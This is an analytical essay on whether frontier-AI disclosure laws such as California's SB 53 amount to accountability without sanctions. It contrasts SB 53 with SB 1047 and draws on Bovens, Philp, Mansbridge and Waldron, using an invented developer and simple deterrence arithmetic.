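# Does mandatory transparency without sanctions count as accountability?

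## The question, and four meanings of "without sanctions"

Frontier AI disclosure laws require the companies that train the most capable AI models to publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. California enacted the first such law in the United States in September 2025. It specifies in some detail what a company must publish but sets no standard of its own for how safe the company's models must be.

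Suppose a developer obeys the law by publishing a complete safety plan on its website on time. Outside experts read the plan and find it weak, because the tests are easy to pass and the company promises to do very little if a model fails them. The law does not penalise weak plans. Has the law held the developer to account?

A legislator who is thinking of copying the statute has to answer this question, and so does a journalist who has to describe the statute in a sentence. People who answer differently tend to disagree about both what accountability requires and what the law punishes. Reading the law carefully settles much of the disagreement before anyone has to choose a definition of accountability.

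### The terms

If the treasurer of a tennis club pins the accounts to the clubhouse door, the club has *transparency*, meaning that information about her conduct is available to others, whether or not anyone asks about it or acts on it. *Answerability* is more demanding because it is a duty to inform someone about one's conduct, and to explain and justify it when asked. The treasurer is answerable if she has to stand up at the annual meeting and tell a member why the new roof cost twice the quote. Transparency can exist without answerability, since the accounts can hang on the door for years without anyone having to explain them. The political scientist Jonathan Fox argued in *The Uncertain Relationship between Transparency and Accountability* (2007) that spreading information does not automatically lead to answerability.

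The *actor* is the person or organisation that has to give the account, here the treasurer. The *forum* is the person or body to whom the actor owes it, here the annual meeting. Bovens (2005) writes in *Public Accountability* that a public manager's forum can be as diffuse as the general public. This matters for AI because a company that posts a document on its website addresses the public at large, not a particular person or body.

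*Consequences* are whatever happens to the actor because of the forum's judgement, formal or informal, good or bad. For example, the members might re-elect the treasurer or stop talking to her at the bar. A *sanction* is one kind of consequence, a formal penalty that a forum or a court can impose, as when a judge orders her to repay the money. Losing customers or reputation may hurt more than a fine, but it is an informal consequence and so not a sanction.

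Scholars disagree about the remaining term, *accountability*. Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* gives a relational definition, in which an actor is obliged to explain itself to a forum that can question and judge it, with possible consequences for the actor. By this definition, the treasurer is accountable because the meeting can vote her out. By a less demanding definition, she is accountable as soon as she has to explain the roof.

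In AI, the actor is usually a *frontier developer*. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, defines this as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The bill places heavier duties on "large" frontier developers, those whose annual revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million. When the governor signed the bill, the San Francisco Public Press counted five companies it covered: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI.

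The main document such a company publishes is its *frontier AI framework*, which explains which capabilities it would treat as dangerous, how it tests for them and what it will do if it finds them. With each new model it also publishes a report that summarises the tests and their results, often inside a longer technical document called a system card or model card. It reports serious incidents to a state office, not to the public. *The State of State AI Law* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025) points out that leading developers already published much of this information voluntarily, under names such as "preparedness" or "responsible scaling" policies. But practice varied between companies, and no law required them to publish a model card.

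### Four arrangements and one invented developer

The phrase "transparency without sanctions" can cover at least four legal arrangements, which differ in which acts carry penalties for the developer. Suppose an invented company, Larkmoor, has trained a frontier model. It can misbehave in several ways. It can publish nothing. It can publish a false report claiming that outside biologists tested the model when none did. It can break its own plan by releasing the model before it finishes the promised tests of whether the model helps people make biological weapons. Or it can follow a poor plan that calls for only a single afternoon of testing.

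Under an *unenforced disclosure duty*, the law requires Larkmoor to publish but sets no penalties at all. SB 53 contains a small example. It requires every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, to publish a basic transparency report with a new model, but its civil penalty clause covers only large frontier developers. If Larkmoor had revenue of $400 million, it would break the law by not publishing the report but would owe no penalty under that clause.

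An *enforced disclosure duty* penalises silence and false statements but not the conduct disclosed. Food labelling often works like this: the manufacturer must print the sugar content correctly but may add as much sugar as it likes. Such a duty would penalise Larkmoor for publishing nothing or for inventing biologists, but not for releasing the model before the tests were finished, provided its report admits this.

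With *enforced own commitments*, the law also penalizes a developer for breaking safety rules it wrote and published itself. SB 53 takes this form for large frontier developers, which face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if they fail to comply with their own frameworks. Only the state's Attorney General can sue to recover the penalty. Larkmoor therefore faces a penalty for the early release, but still not for the afternoon of testing, because that was what it had promised in its own plan.

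This gives companies an incentive to promise little, because each promise gives the Attorney General something more to enforce. SB 53 limits the problem somewhat. A framework has to cover ten listed topics, so Larkmoor cannot publish a blank one, and it may face a penalty for a misleading statement if it calls its afternoon of testing rigorous. But a weak approach to all ten topics appears to satisfy the statute if the company describes it honestly.

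An *enforced outside standard* penalises conduct that falls below a standard set by someone other than the developer. The example used here is SB 1047, a California bill that failed in 2024. The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), in AGORA's copy, would have required developers to take "reasonable care" that a model does not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It would also have forbidden them to release a model while such a risk remained. To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could have asked whether its safety plan was inferior to those of companies with comparably powerful models, so a plan that called for only an afternoon of testing could have counted against the developer.

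Even under SB 1047, the Attorney General could generally have sought a fine from a developer only if a violation caused death, injury, theft or damage to property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. For other violations, the main remedy was a court order, though a separate penalty applied to violations of the bill's whistleblower protections that also broke the state's Labor Code. Fines for harm or imminent threats were capped at 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat violation. For a model at the bill's $100 million entry threshold, the caps would have been $10 million and $30 million.

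The table below shows which of Larkmoor's acts carry a penalty. It assumes that a law that penalizes breaking a plan or having a poor one also penalizes silence and false reports, as both California texts do.

| Arrangement | Publishes nothing | Publishes a false report | Breaks its own plan | Keeps to a poor plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unenforced disclosure duty | No penalty | No penalty | No penalty | No penalty |
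| Enforced disclosure duty | Penalty | Penalty | No penalty | No penalty |
| Enforced own commitments | Penalty | Penalty | Penalty | No penalty |
| Enforced outside standard | Penalty | Penalty | Penalty | Penalty (under SB 1047, a court order, with a fine only after harm or an imminent threat) |

The table covers only penalties in the disclosure law itself. Laws on fraud, consumer protection and negligence still apply, and SB 53 expressly leaves other legal remedies intact. The table also omits informal consequences. Customers may leave Larkmoor under any of the four arrangements, including the one with no penalties.

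The weak plan from the opening example belongs in the last column, where only an enforced outside standard would bring a penalty. SB 53 does have sanctions, but they apply to missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents and breaches of the company's own framework, not to dangerous conduct itself. The San Francisco Public Press was therefore mistaken when it divided the $1 million maximum by 50 deaths and arrived at $20,000 per life. Causing deaths is not a listed violation, although a developer that caused them might well have breached its framework. Someone who believes that SB 53 holds the developer of a weak plan to account has to point to something other than a penalty, such as the questions an official might ask or the reaction of people who read the plan.

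### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California passed its present law after a tougher bill, SB 1047, failed. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced that bill in February 2024. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) that developers would have had to submit their safety plans to the Attorney General, who could have held them liable if models under their direct control caused harm or imminent threats to public safety. From 2026 they would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year. The San Francisco Public Press counted 165 companies and organisations that registered their opposition. According to Phillips-Robins and Singer, the provisions that caused the controversy included the new liability, a requirement that developers be able to shut their models down completely, and a requirement that cloud providers monitor customers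 who buy enough computing power to train such a model.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. His stated reasons had less to do with sanctions than the later history might suggest. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, and that the bill might give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it applied stringent standards to large systems even when they performed basic functions. He did not mention liability, and he wrote that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable."

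That same month Newsom asked three scholars with ties to California, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to prepare a report on how the state should proceed. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) appeared in its final form on 17 June 2025. It took no position on any particular bill. It recommended public disclosure, outside evaluation, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting incidents, under the motto "trust but verify". It based its case partly on how little outsiders knew, citing a 2024 index of company transparency in which major developers scored on average 47% for what they disclosed about risks and 31% for what they disclosed about their efforts to reduce them. The report also stated that disclosure often needs to be accompanied by verification.

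Senator Scott Wiener then rebuilt SB 53, a smaller bill he had already introduced, around the experts' recommendations. In a press release of 9 July 2025, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, he presented the new duties as a way to turn the companies' voluntary commitments into law. Late amendments that summer cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and removed the requirement for outside audits, according to the San Francisco Public Press. The final text also lacks the provision in SB 1047 that would have let the Attorney General read the passages a company had blacked out of its safety plan.

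There was a respectable argument for starting with disclosure. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored SB 53, told the San Francisco Public Press that nobody yet knows exactly what the harms from AI will be. He called transparency requirements "evidence-generating policy" that can help legislators aim later rules. On this view, a state that doesn't know what a good safety plan looks like should collect some plans before it punishes bad ones. This argument supports delaying penalties better than it supports calling developers accountable in the meantime.

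Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after he vetoed SB 1047, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The fines shrank, but the bigger difference is what a developer can be fined for. SB 1047 would have made reasonable care a legal duty. In SB 53, the Legislature's opening findings state its intent to create more transparency and add that safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care", but none of the operative sections requires developers to take it. The law firm Goodwin, in *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), calls SB 1047 "a stricter version of the new law", which rather understates the change.

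## Choosing a definition: accountability that requires consequences

Bovens, a professor of public administration at Utrecht University, developed the relational definition of accountability with the European Union in mind. Critics complained that the EU lacked accountability, and he wanted a way to tell whether an official or agency was subject to any accountability before people argued about whether it was enough. Someone reading a frontier AI law has much the same problem.

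### The parts of the definition

Bovens lists seven elements of accountability: (1) there is a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which (2) the actor is obliged (3) to explain and justify (4) its own conduct, (5) the forum can ask questions, (6) the forum can pass judgement, and (7) the actor "may face consequences".

Most of these elements exclude something that people loosely call accountability. A company that issues a brochure about its values has not justified its conduct. A company that publishes what it likes, when it likes, has no obligation, although Bovens does accept self-imposed obligations, such as a voluntary audit. A company that publishes to nobody in particular may have no forum. Bovens therefore says that transparency alone is not enough, because it "does not necessarily involve scrutiny by a specific forum". This is slightly at odds with his earlier remark that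 a forum can be as diffuse as the general public. By 2007 he was more cautious, and treated how far public reporting amounts to a full accountability mechanism as an empirical question, since the possibility of judgement and sanctions is often missing.

The process has three phases. In the information phase, the tennis club's treasurer gives the members her accounts. In the debate phase, they ask why the roof cost twice the quote, and she tries to justify the expense. In the last phase, they judge her answer and decide what to do about it.

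Bovens also treats accountability as retrospective, so the actor accounts for what it has already done. A frontier AI framework consists mostly of promises about the future. By his definition, Larkmoor begins to give an account only when it reports how it carried out those promises, or when someone asks it to justify promising so little.

People also use "accountable" simply as praise. Bovens (2010), in *Two Concepts of Accountability*, distinguishes accountability as a virtue, roughly being open, fair and responsive, from accountability as a mechanism, which means that someone can call an actor to account. He cites Melvin Dubnick's survey of bills proposed in the US Congress between 2001 and 2006. In each two-year term, 50 to 70 bills had "accountability" in the title, but the word hardly appeared again in most of them. A developer that published candid test results before any law required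 it to might well deserve the praise, but it would not be subject to accountability as a mechanism if nobody could do anything about the results.

### Why include consequences, and what "may" means

Bovens acknowledges that some scholars would end the definition at the debate phase. He sides with those who also require the possibility of sanctions, which in his view separates "non-committal provision of information" from being held to account. Brandsma (2007), in *Accountability deficits in European 'Comitology' decision-making*, sorts the meanings of accountability in the literature into two groups, "giving account" and "holding to account". In ordinary speech, too, a treasurer who explains the roof to members with no power over her has given an account, but it is harder to say that they have held her to account.

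Bovens nevertheless avoids the word "sanction" in his definition, partly because it sounds too legal. In many countries an ombudsman, an official who investigates complaints against public bodies, cannot punish anyone but can be very effective at getting people redress. The word also suggests fault-finding, whereas forums often approve of what they hear and sometimes reward it.

His list of admissible consequences is therefore long. It includes fines, criminal penalties, a forum's veto or amendment of the actor's decision, and a parliament's call for a minister to resign, which may rest only on an unwritten rule. It also includes informal consequences, such as having to give an account in front of television cameras and the damage that bad publicity does to a career. His example is Edith Cresson, a former European commissioner who faced allegations of nepotism and corruption. The forum need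 not impose the consequences itself. An audit office can expose waste and leave it to parliament to press the minister, who then presses the head of the agency.

Under Bovens's definition the actor "may face" consequences, and he is explicit that they have to be possible but need not occur. This is sensible, because otherwise a treasurer with flawless accounts would be unaccountable for as long as the members kept re-electing her. He does not say, however, how likely the consequences have to be. A statutory power that everyone knows no official will ever use fits the words "may face", but whether it serves the definition's purpose depends on what the actor expects to happen.

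### When a possible penalty restrains anyone

Grant and Keohane (2005) observe in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* that accountability always operates after the fact but can still affect conduct beforehand, because powerful people who expect sanctions may decide not to abuse their position. A simple inequality makes the argument precise.

Let G be what the actor gains by breaking a rule, S the size of the penalty, and p the probability that the actor ends up paying it. An actor that cares only about money and is indifferent to risk expects to make G − p × S by breaking the rule and nothing extra by keeping it. The rule restrains this actor when

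p × S > G

Suppose Larkmoor has promised to finish its biological weapons tests before it releases a model. Skipping them and releasing three weeks early would bring in an extra $6 million. If the fine is $10 million and Larkmoor thinks it has a 50% chance of paying, the expected penalty is $5 million and the early release is worth it. At 70%, the expected penalty is $7 million and Larkmoor waits. The break-even probability is the gain divided by the fine (G/S), which is 60% here. If the fine were only $5 million, Larkmoor would come out ahead by releasing early even if it were certain to pay.

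The probability p is the chance that someone discovers the breach, the forum decides to act, and the case succeeds. If these steps have chances of 50%, 50% and 80%, each given the one before, then p is 20%. The expected cost of a $10 million fine falls to $2 million, and the fine would have to exceed $30 million to restrain Larkmoor.

Disclosure can raise the expected penalty by making discovery more likely. If published reports ensured that someone noticed the breach, the probability of a fine (p) would double to 40% and the expected penalty would double to $4 million. But the expected penalty is p multiplied by the size of the fine (S), so it is zero when there is no fine, even with perfect disclosure. It is also zero when nobody can discover a breach, however large the fine.

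Informal consequences belong on the same side as the fine. Let L be the business Larkmoor would lose if the breach became known and customers reacted, and q the probability of that happening. The condition becomes

p × S + q × L > G

A 25% chance of losing $12 million in contracts adds an expected loss of $3 million to the $4 million from the fine, which is enough to make Larkmoor wait. Without the fine, and at the same 25% chance, customers would need to withdraw more than $24 million in contracts to make it wait. A law that requires disclosure but doesn't punish what is disclosed relies on the expected loss from customers, q × L, being large.

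A fine for bad conduct can make the disclosed information worse unless someone checks it, which favours the defenders of disclosure without sanctions. Larkmoor itself writes the report that would reveal its breach. Suppose an honest report leads to the $10 million fine for certain, while a false one has a 30% chance of discovery, after which Larkmoor pays the $10 million plus another $10 million for lying. Lying then costs an expected $6 million, compared with $10 million for honesty. With these penalties, honesty is cheaper only if the chance of catching the lie exceeds 50%.

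The inequality describes an unusually calculating company. Many managers obey laws because they are laws, some fear a small risk more than the arithmetic warrants, and none knows p to the nearest 10%. The inequality is still a fair test of what the law itself contributes, because a company that would have behaved well anyway did not need the law.

It also suggests that "may face" is most usefully read as requiring a consequence likely enough, and large enough, for a sensible actor to take into account. A one-in-a-million chance of a fine is a possibility, but it restrains nobody. If a penalty is effective, every actor may comply and no fine may ever be issued, so an empty enforcement record proves little by itself. Bovens does not put it this way, but he notes that many actors anticipate a forum's negative evaluation and adjust their policies accordingly.

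### Other definitions that include sanctions

Scholars disagree less about the definition of accountability than they appear to. Schillemans (2013), in *The Public Accountability Review*, analysed 210 articles from six disciplines, partly because he suspected that social scientists exaggerate how much their concepts differ. Definitions that combine explanation with some form of enforcement appear in public administration, international relations and the study of democracy.

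In 1999, the political scientist Andreas Schedler provided an influential definition of accountability that combined answerability with enforcement, the capacity to impose sanctions on officials who violate their public duties. Pasquino and Pelizzo (2023), in *The three faces of accountability*, read him strictly and conclude that accountability proper needs both. They argue that journalists and civic groups can call a government to account but cannot hold it to account, because they have no power to punish it. On this reading, a newspaper that exposes Larkmoor's afternoon of testing has only helped to make the company answer. In their model, however, voters do the enforcing. Nobody can vote a company out of office, so anyone who applies their test to an AI developer has to replace voters with a regulator or a court.

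But Schedler himself treated information, justification and punishment as matters of degree, and allowed that people could still legitimately speak of accountability when one or even two of them were missing. Both sides can therefore quote him. Pasquino and Pelizzo mention that some scholars have proposed a compromise, calling answerability "soft" accountability and enforcement "hard" accountability. This settles the terms, but not whether soft accountability restrains anyone.

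Grant and Keohane set the most demanding conditions. For them, accountability implies that some actors have the right to hold others to a set of standards, to judge whether those others have met the standards, and to impose sanctions if they have not. Information and sanctions are necessary but not sufficient, because people must also recognise the standards as legitimate and agree on who is entitled to apply them.

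Bovens's definition lets the forum pass judgement but doesn't specify a standard to judge against. This matters when the commitments being enforced are Larkmoor's own, because a forum that could judge only against Larkmoor's document could not fault the afternoon of testing. Under Grant and Keohane's definition, Larkmoor is accountable for keeping its commitments but not for the quality of its plan, because no outside standard for plans exists and nobody has the right to punish a poor one.

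Their conditions also exclude many things that restrain powerful actors. A state that backs down because a rival threatens it has not been accountable to the rival, since neither recognises a standard or a right to judge. Grant and Keohane also exclude checks and balances that stop an action in advance, such as a president's veto, but they count impeachment, which comes afterwards. By the same logic, requiring Larkmoor to obtain a licence before each release would check its power, perhaps more effectively than any penalty, but it would not be accountability.

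### Is the public a private company's principal?

The legal philosopher Waldron (2014), in *Accountability*, divides the concept differently. In his forensic accountability, a tribunal assesses a person's actions against an established norm, as when a court tries a corrupt ruler. The person is accountable to the law, and it matters little who sits on the tribunal. In agent accountability, an agent owes an account to a principal, the person for whom the agent acts. Waldron's example is an estate agent handling a house purchase. The client may demand to know what the agent has been doing, decide for herself how to assess it, and dismiss the agent if dissatisfied.

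Waldron accepts that forensic accountability is bound up with sanctions but, like the political theorist Mark Philp, denies that agent accountability is. An estate agent handles his client's business, so he owes her an account whenever she asks, even if she trusts him completely, his work is impeccable and nobody is thinking of firing him. Waldron's view is closer to Bovens's than it first appears, because the client always has the power to end the relationship. His point is that the agent's duty to explain does not depend on whether she is considering using that power.

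This argument depends on the agent's position, which makes it hard for a supporter of disclosure without sanctions to apply it to AI developers. The estate agent owes an account because he deals with the client's property and acts in her name. Larkmoor spends its investors' money and acts in its own name, so if it has principals, they are its shareholders.

The state gives companies their legal form, including limited liability, but this is a weak reason to say that the public has delegated power to them. By that reasoning, every incorporated bakery would be an agent of the public, and few people think a bakery owes the whole town an explanation of its business. The claim is stronger when a government agency hires a developer to do public work, though it then covers only that work.

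Grant and Keohane offer a better basis for the public's claim. They contrast a delegation model, in which powerful actors answer to those who entrusted them with power, with a participation model, in which they answer to those whom their actions affect. People who live near Larkmoor's offices, or on another continent, never entrusted it with anything, but they could die in an epidemic that someone started with its model's help. Bovens reaches a compatible conclusion by pointing out that many forums are not principals. For example, courts and medical disciplinary tribunals do not employ the people they judge.

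So the public can have a claim on Larkmoor without being its principal. But it can't then use Waldron's argument that an account is due regardless of sanctions, because that argument depends on the agency relationship. A legislature can create a duty to explain by statute, but it must defend that duty on other grounds, such as the risk to third parties. For the duty to count as accountability under Grant and Keohane's definition, the legislature would also have to give someone the right to impose a sanction.

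Waldron's argument does fit the officials who receive the developers' reports. Attorneys general and state safety offices work for the public and handle its business, so they owe it an account of what they did with those reports, even if nobody suspects them of neglect.

As the public's agent, a developer would also have to do more than most talk of transparency suggests. Waldron says that an agent has to give his principal the information, if at all possible in a form she can understand, and may not leave her to piece the facts together. A system card that only specialists could follow would not meet that duty.

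### Does embarrassment count as a consequence?

The obvious objection to Bovens's definition concerns his long list of consequences. If embarrassment counts, almost any compulsory disclosure seems to qualify as accountability, because almost any document might embarrass its author. His careful distinction between transparency and accountability would disappear. Counting only formal penalties, however, would exclude too much. A parliamentary committee usually cannot fine a minister, and neither can an ombudsman, but few people would say that a minister questioned by a committee for three hours on television had faced no accountability.

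Some writers define consequences even more broadly than Bovens. GPSA's *Social Accountability and the Effectiveness of Sanctions* (2022), a background paper from a World Bank partnership that supports citizens' monitoring of public services, defines a sanction as "the threat or imposition of a punishment for transgressing a rule or norm" and includes social sanctions (informal consequences, in this report's terms) alongside formal ones. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* goes further and counts a change in the course of action as a possible consequence. On that view, Larkmoor would face a consequence if it rewrote its plan after criticism. This makes the definition awkward as a test, because it treats the restraint that people hope accountability will produce as a sign that accountability exists.

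The best reply to the objection is that consequences are only one of Bovens's seven elements, and the other six have to hold as well. Suppose Larkmoor publishes its plan and a few people mock it online. The company's managers are embarrassed, but nobody could require them to explain anything. Now suppose a legislative committee summons the chief executive, asks why the company tests for biological weapons risks in a single afternoon, and publishes a finding that her answer was inadequate. Two hospitals read the finding and cancel their contracts. The managers may be no more embarrassed than before, but this time the embarrassment and the lost business follow from a forum's judgement of an account the company had to give.

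This reply preserves the definition, but it means that a disclosure law does not create accountability just by putting a document on a website for everyone to read. Some particular body must take the document up and be able to demand answers. A critic might say that the public often holds institutions to account without such a body, and Bovens himself offers some support for this. School inspectors in the Netherlands and the UK publish their reports on individual schools online. He found little evidence that many parents act on the detailed reports, whether by complaining or by moving their children, yet local head teachers increasingly felt that they had to account for themselves in public, apparently under pressure from an audience that mostly took no action.

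The school case is weaker support for AI disclosure than it looks. An outside inspector wrote those reports, and head teachers would probably have worried less about reports they had written themselves. Parents could also compare a school's results with those of similar schools nearby. A frontier developer, by contrast, writes its own framework and chooses many of its own tests.

Even embarrassment that comes from a proper forum may be too small to matter. It is part of q × L in the inequality, and L is small for a company whose customers have nowhere else to go, however harsh the committee's finding. An informal consequence can therefore satisfy the definition without restraining the company.

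### Scoring a regime with the accountability cube

Because so much depends on degree, a yes-or-no test loses information. *The Accountability Cube* (Brandsma and Schillemans, 2013) proposes an instrument for mapping how intense an accountability process is, and demonstrates it on Dutch and Danish civil servants who contribute to European decision-making. The cube has a dimension for each of Bovens's phases, covering how much information the actor provides, how much the actor and the forum discuss it, and what consequences the forum can attach, so a relationship can score high on one dimension and low on another.

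The separation is useful because someone who looked only for the power to punish would have found the civil servants' accountability satisfactory. Many of them sit on the committees through which national governments oversee how the European Commission implements EU law. Their superiors at home could generally reward or sanction them, but did not actively process information about the committee work and did not often discuss it.

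The scores below are rough illustrations. The Larkmoor example assumes that the company reports honestly and that no official ever asks it a question.

| Relationship | Information | Discussion | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasurer pins up the accounts, and the club holds no meeting | High | Low | Low |
| Ombudsman investigates a public agency | High | High | Low, unless parliament acts on the report |
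| Dutch or Danish superior of an EU committee member | Low | Low | High |
| Larkmoor under enforced own commitments | High | Low | Some for a broken promise, none for a poor plan |

On the cube, the four legal arrangements, which run from an unenforced disclosure duty to an enforced outside standard, differ only along the consequences dimension. None of them, by itself, requires anyone to question the developer. A law could impose heavy fines and still require no discussion until a case reached court.

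Combining the scores into one number brings back the dispute over definitions. Suppose a regime scores 9 out of 10 for information, 6 for discussion and 0 for consequences. Adding the scores gives 15 out of 30, a middling result that fits Schedler's tolerance for missing elements. Multiplying them gives zero, which fits Bovens's view that every element is necessary. The three separate scores are more useful than either combined score to a legislator who wants to improve the regime, because they show that a longer reporting form would add very little.

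## Choosing a definition: answerability alone

Sanctions feature so heavily in writing on accountability that some scholars think the word has come to mean punishment. GPSA cites Schedler and the political scientist Jane Mansbridge for this view, though it doubts that accountability and punishment are fully synonymous. Other scholars define accountability without sanctions. Anyone who believes a disclosure law holds a developer to account, even though it doesn't punish poor plans, needs such a definition.

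### Philp's definition

Philp (2009), in *Delimiting Democratic Accountability*, holds that a person is accountable for a matter when an individual, body or institution can require her to report and to explain or justify her conduct in that matter. A tennis club's treasurer is accountable to the members for spending on the club's roof if they can make her explain the bill, but she is not accountable to them for her own mortgage. She is accountable for the roof spending even if the members have no power to dismiss her or make her repay the money.

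This definition keeps the relationship, the obligation, the explanation and the questions from Bovens's seven elements, but leaves out the forum's judgement and the consequences.

Philp objects that people inflate the concept of accountability. He argues that it needs careful specification, and that theorists distort it when they use it to serve their models and principles. He thinks this also does practical harm, because demands based on an inflated concept can threaten the consolidation of democracy.

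If the definition of accountability includes punishment, anyone who shows that the treasurer ought to explain herself could seem to have also shown that someone ought to be able to punish her. That second claim needs its own argument. The members may want explanations from a volunteer but not the power to fine her, since nobody would take the job if they had it. Separating the two ideas also makes it easier to ask whether the threat of punishment improves people's explanations or makes them more evasive.

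The drawback of the narrower definition is that we learn much less about what might happen to someone when we hear that she is accountable. Suppose a state office could require Larkmoor to explain its single afternoon of testing. By Philp's definition, Larkmoor would be accountable for its testing even if its answer were feeble and the office could do nothing about it. By Bovens's definition, Larkmoor would be accountable only if it could also face consequences.

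### Inquiries that cannot punish

People already speak of some bodies in the way Philp's definition suggests. A British public inquiry under the Inquiries Act 2005 can summon witnesses, demand documents and publish its findings, but it cannot determine anyone's civil or criminal liability. In 2023 the Covid-19 inquiry demanded WhatsApp messages from Boris Johnson's time as prime minister. The government went to court to withhold those it considered irrelevant, and lost. The inquiry could not fine a minister for mishandling the pandemic, but it would be odd to say that ministers who gave evidence under those conditions had not had to account for themselves.

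This example does less damage to Bovens's definition than it might seem, because his list of consequences already includes bad publicity.

A better test is a case with no significant consequences. An inquiry might make a former minister spend three days explaining a decision he took in office, even though he has retired for good and doesn't care what the newspapers print about him. Most people would probably say that the inquiry had called him to account. Bovens could reply that its critical finding is itself a consequence, but then the seventh element of his definition, consequences, would add nothing to the sixth, the forum's judgement. The case favours Philp, although legislatures aren't trying to restrain retired ministers who don't care about their reputations.

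An inquiry cannot punish the conduct it investigates, but it does depend on penalties for withholding evidence. Under the 2005 Act, a person who ignores its demand for evidence without a reasonable excuse commits a crime, and a court can send them to prison. In disclosure-law terms, this is an enforced disclosure duty with questioning added.

Philp's definition therefore depends on what it means that someone "can require" an explanation. On one reading, a right to demand the explanation is enough. The treasurer would then remain accountable even if she didn't answer, because her silence would break the club's rules. On a stricter reading, the forum must also have some means of getting an answer. The stricter reading suits a law for AI developers better, since a company with good lawyers will soon discover whether it can ignore a question without consequences. On that reading, an unenforced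 disclosure duty would rarely make anyone accountable, even if it came with a right to ask questions.

### Actors who already share the aim

Jane Mansbridge's case against relying on sanctions is based on agents' motives. *A 'Selection Model' of Political Representation* (Mansbridge, 2008) describes two ways a principal, such as a voter, can get good conduct from an agent, such as a politician. Under the sanctions model, the principal assumes the agent's interests conflict with her own, so she monitors the agent and punishes lapses. Under the selection model, she looks for someone who already wants what she wants and has a verifiable reputation for competence and honesty. If she chooses well, she needs to do relatively little monitoring or punishing.

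*Political Representation* (2006), a philosophy blog's account of Mansbridge's argument, compares this with giving academics tenure, appointing judges for life and hiring a nanny. In each case, people choose very carefully and then mostly leave the person alone.

Mansbridge argues that selection is efficient when agents face unpredictable decisions, are hard to monitor and need to act flexibly. Agents chosen this way must still explain themselves, so she pairs selection with what she calls narrative and deliberative accountability, which rest on explanation and discussion. She has also proposed ways for citizens to hold such discussions outside elections, to supplement control through the threat of sanctions.

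#### When a fine weakens a good motive

The blog also reports her claim that external incentives can "crowd out" the motives that made someone behave well in the first place. The inequality used earlier to decide whether a penalty restrains an actor has no term for such motives, but it is easy to add one. Let C be the profit that Larkmoor's managers would give up, with no fine in prospect, to avoid breaking a promise about safety. Leaving aside lost customers, they keep the promise when

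C + p × S > G

where p × S is the expected fine and G is the gain from breaking the promise, as before. If the managers come to regard the fine as the price of breaking the promise, C falls. The fine strengthens their overall restraint only if its expected cost, p × S, is larger than the fall in C.

Suppose C is $5 million without a fine and $3 million with one. With a 20% chance of being paid, SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation adds an expected $200,000. The managers would then break the promise for any gain above $3.2 million, compared with $5 million without a fine. A $20 million fine at the same odds would add $4 million, raising the threshold to $7 million.

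The figures are invented, and in laboratory games sanctions have sometimes increased cooperation and sometimes reduced it. But if crowding out does occur, it is mainly an argument against small fines, and a weaker one against fines in general. That is a problem for California, whose fines are small compared with the revenue of the companies that face them.

#### Does a company resemble a public-spirited official?

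Frontier AI development fits Mansbridge's description of when selection is efficient. Developers face decisions that legislators cannot foresee, their work is hard for outsiders to monitor, and a rigid testing rule may be out of date within a year. But selection is possible only with shared aims and a principal to do the selecting.

Larkmoor's managers share some of the public's aims, such as not wanting anyone to start an epidemic with their model's help. But they also want to release the model before their competitors release theirs, and the two aims conflict when a safety test is slow and the risk falls mostly on strangers. A politician has donors and a party to please, but Larkmoor's managers have shareholders who are entitled to the profits and can replace them.

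Some developers have tried to build a public purpose into the company. Anthropic, for example, is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company's conduct affects. This gives directors some legal room to act on good motives. Under Delaware law, however, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the balance, so the people a bad decision would harm cannot use this duty to demand an explanation.

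The public did not choose Larkmoor either. *Against Accountability* (Mansbridge 2010) describes citizens who select representatives for their internal motivation and replace them when their aims no longer match the citizens' own. Nobody can replace a frontier developer this way. The nearest equivalent would be a licence, which a regulator would grant only to companies with a good record and could later withdraw. Mansbridge's argument is therefore a better case for licensing developers than for a law that lets any company build a frontier model as long as it publishes a plan.

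Disclosure could still help with her requirement of a verifiable reputation. Government agencies choosing a supplier and engineers choosing an employer could both use honest test results to compare developers. But they would need a way to check those results, because an untrustworthy company can also publish a reassuring document.

Mansbridge keeps a role for sanctions. In her 2010 lecture she describes a selection "core" and a sanction "periphery", and argues that the more corrupt a regime is, the more it must rely on sanctions. In the journal version of her earlier paper, she also explains why the two kinds of motivation are always mixed. *Measuring Representation*, which criticises her approach, notes that she wants selection and sanctions to be equal partners.

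A sanction can also protect good motives. If Larkmoor delays a release for three weeks to finish its tests and a less careful rival does not, Larkmoor loses customers. If both companies faced a penalty for releasing before their tests were finished, Larkmoor would lose fewer customers by being cautious. Mansbridge's argument may well describe individual safety researchers at a developer, but it is a poor reason to trust the company as a whole.

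### Candour and the aviation reporting system

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia as it approached Dulles Airport, near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood their approach clearance and descended too early. About six weeks before, a United Airlines crew had made much the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but there was no national system for passing the warning on to TWA's.

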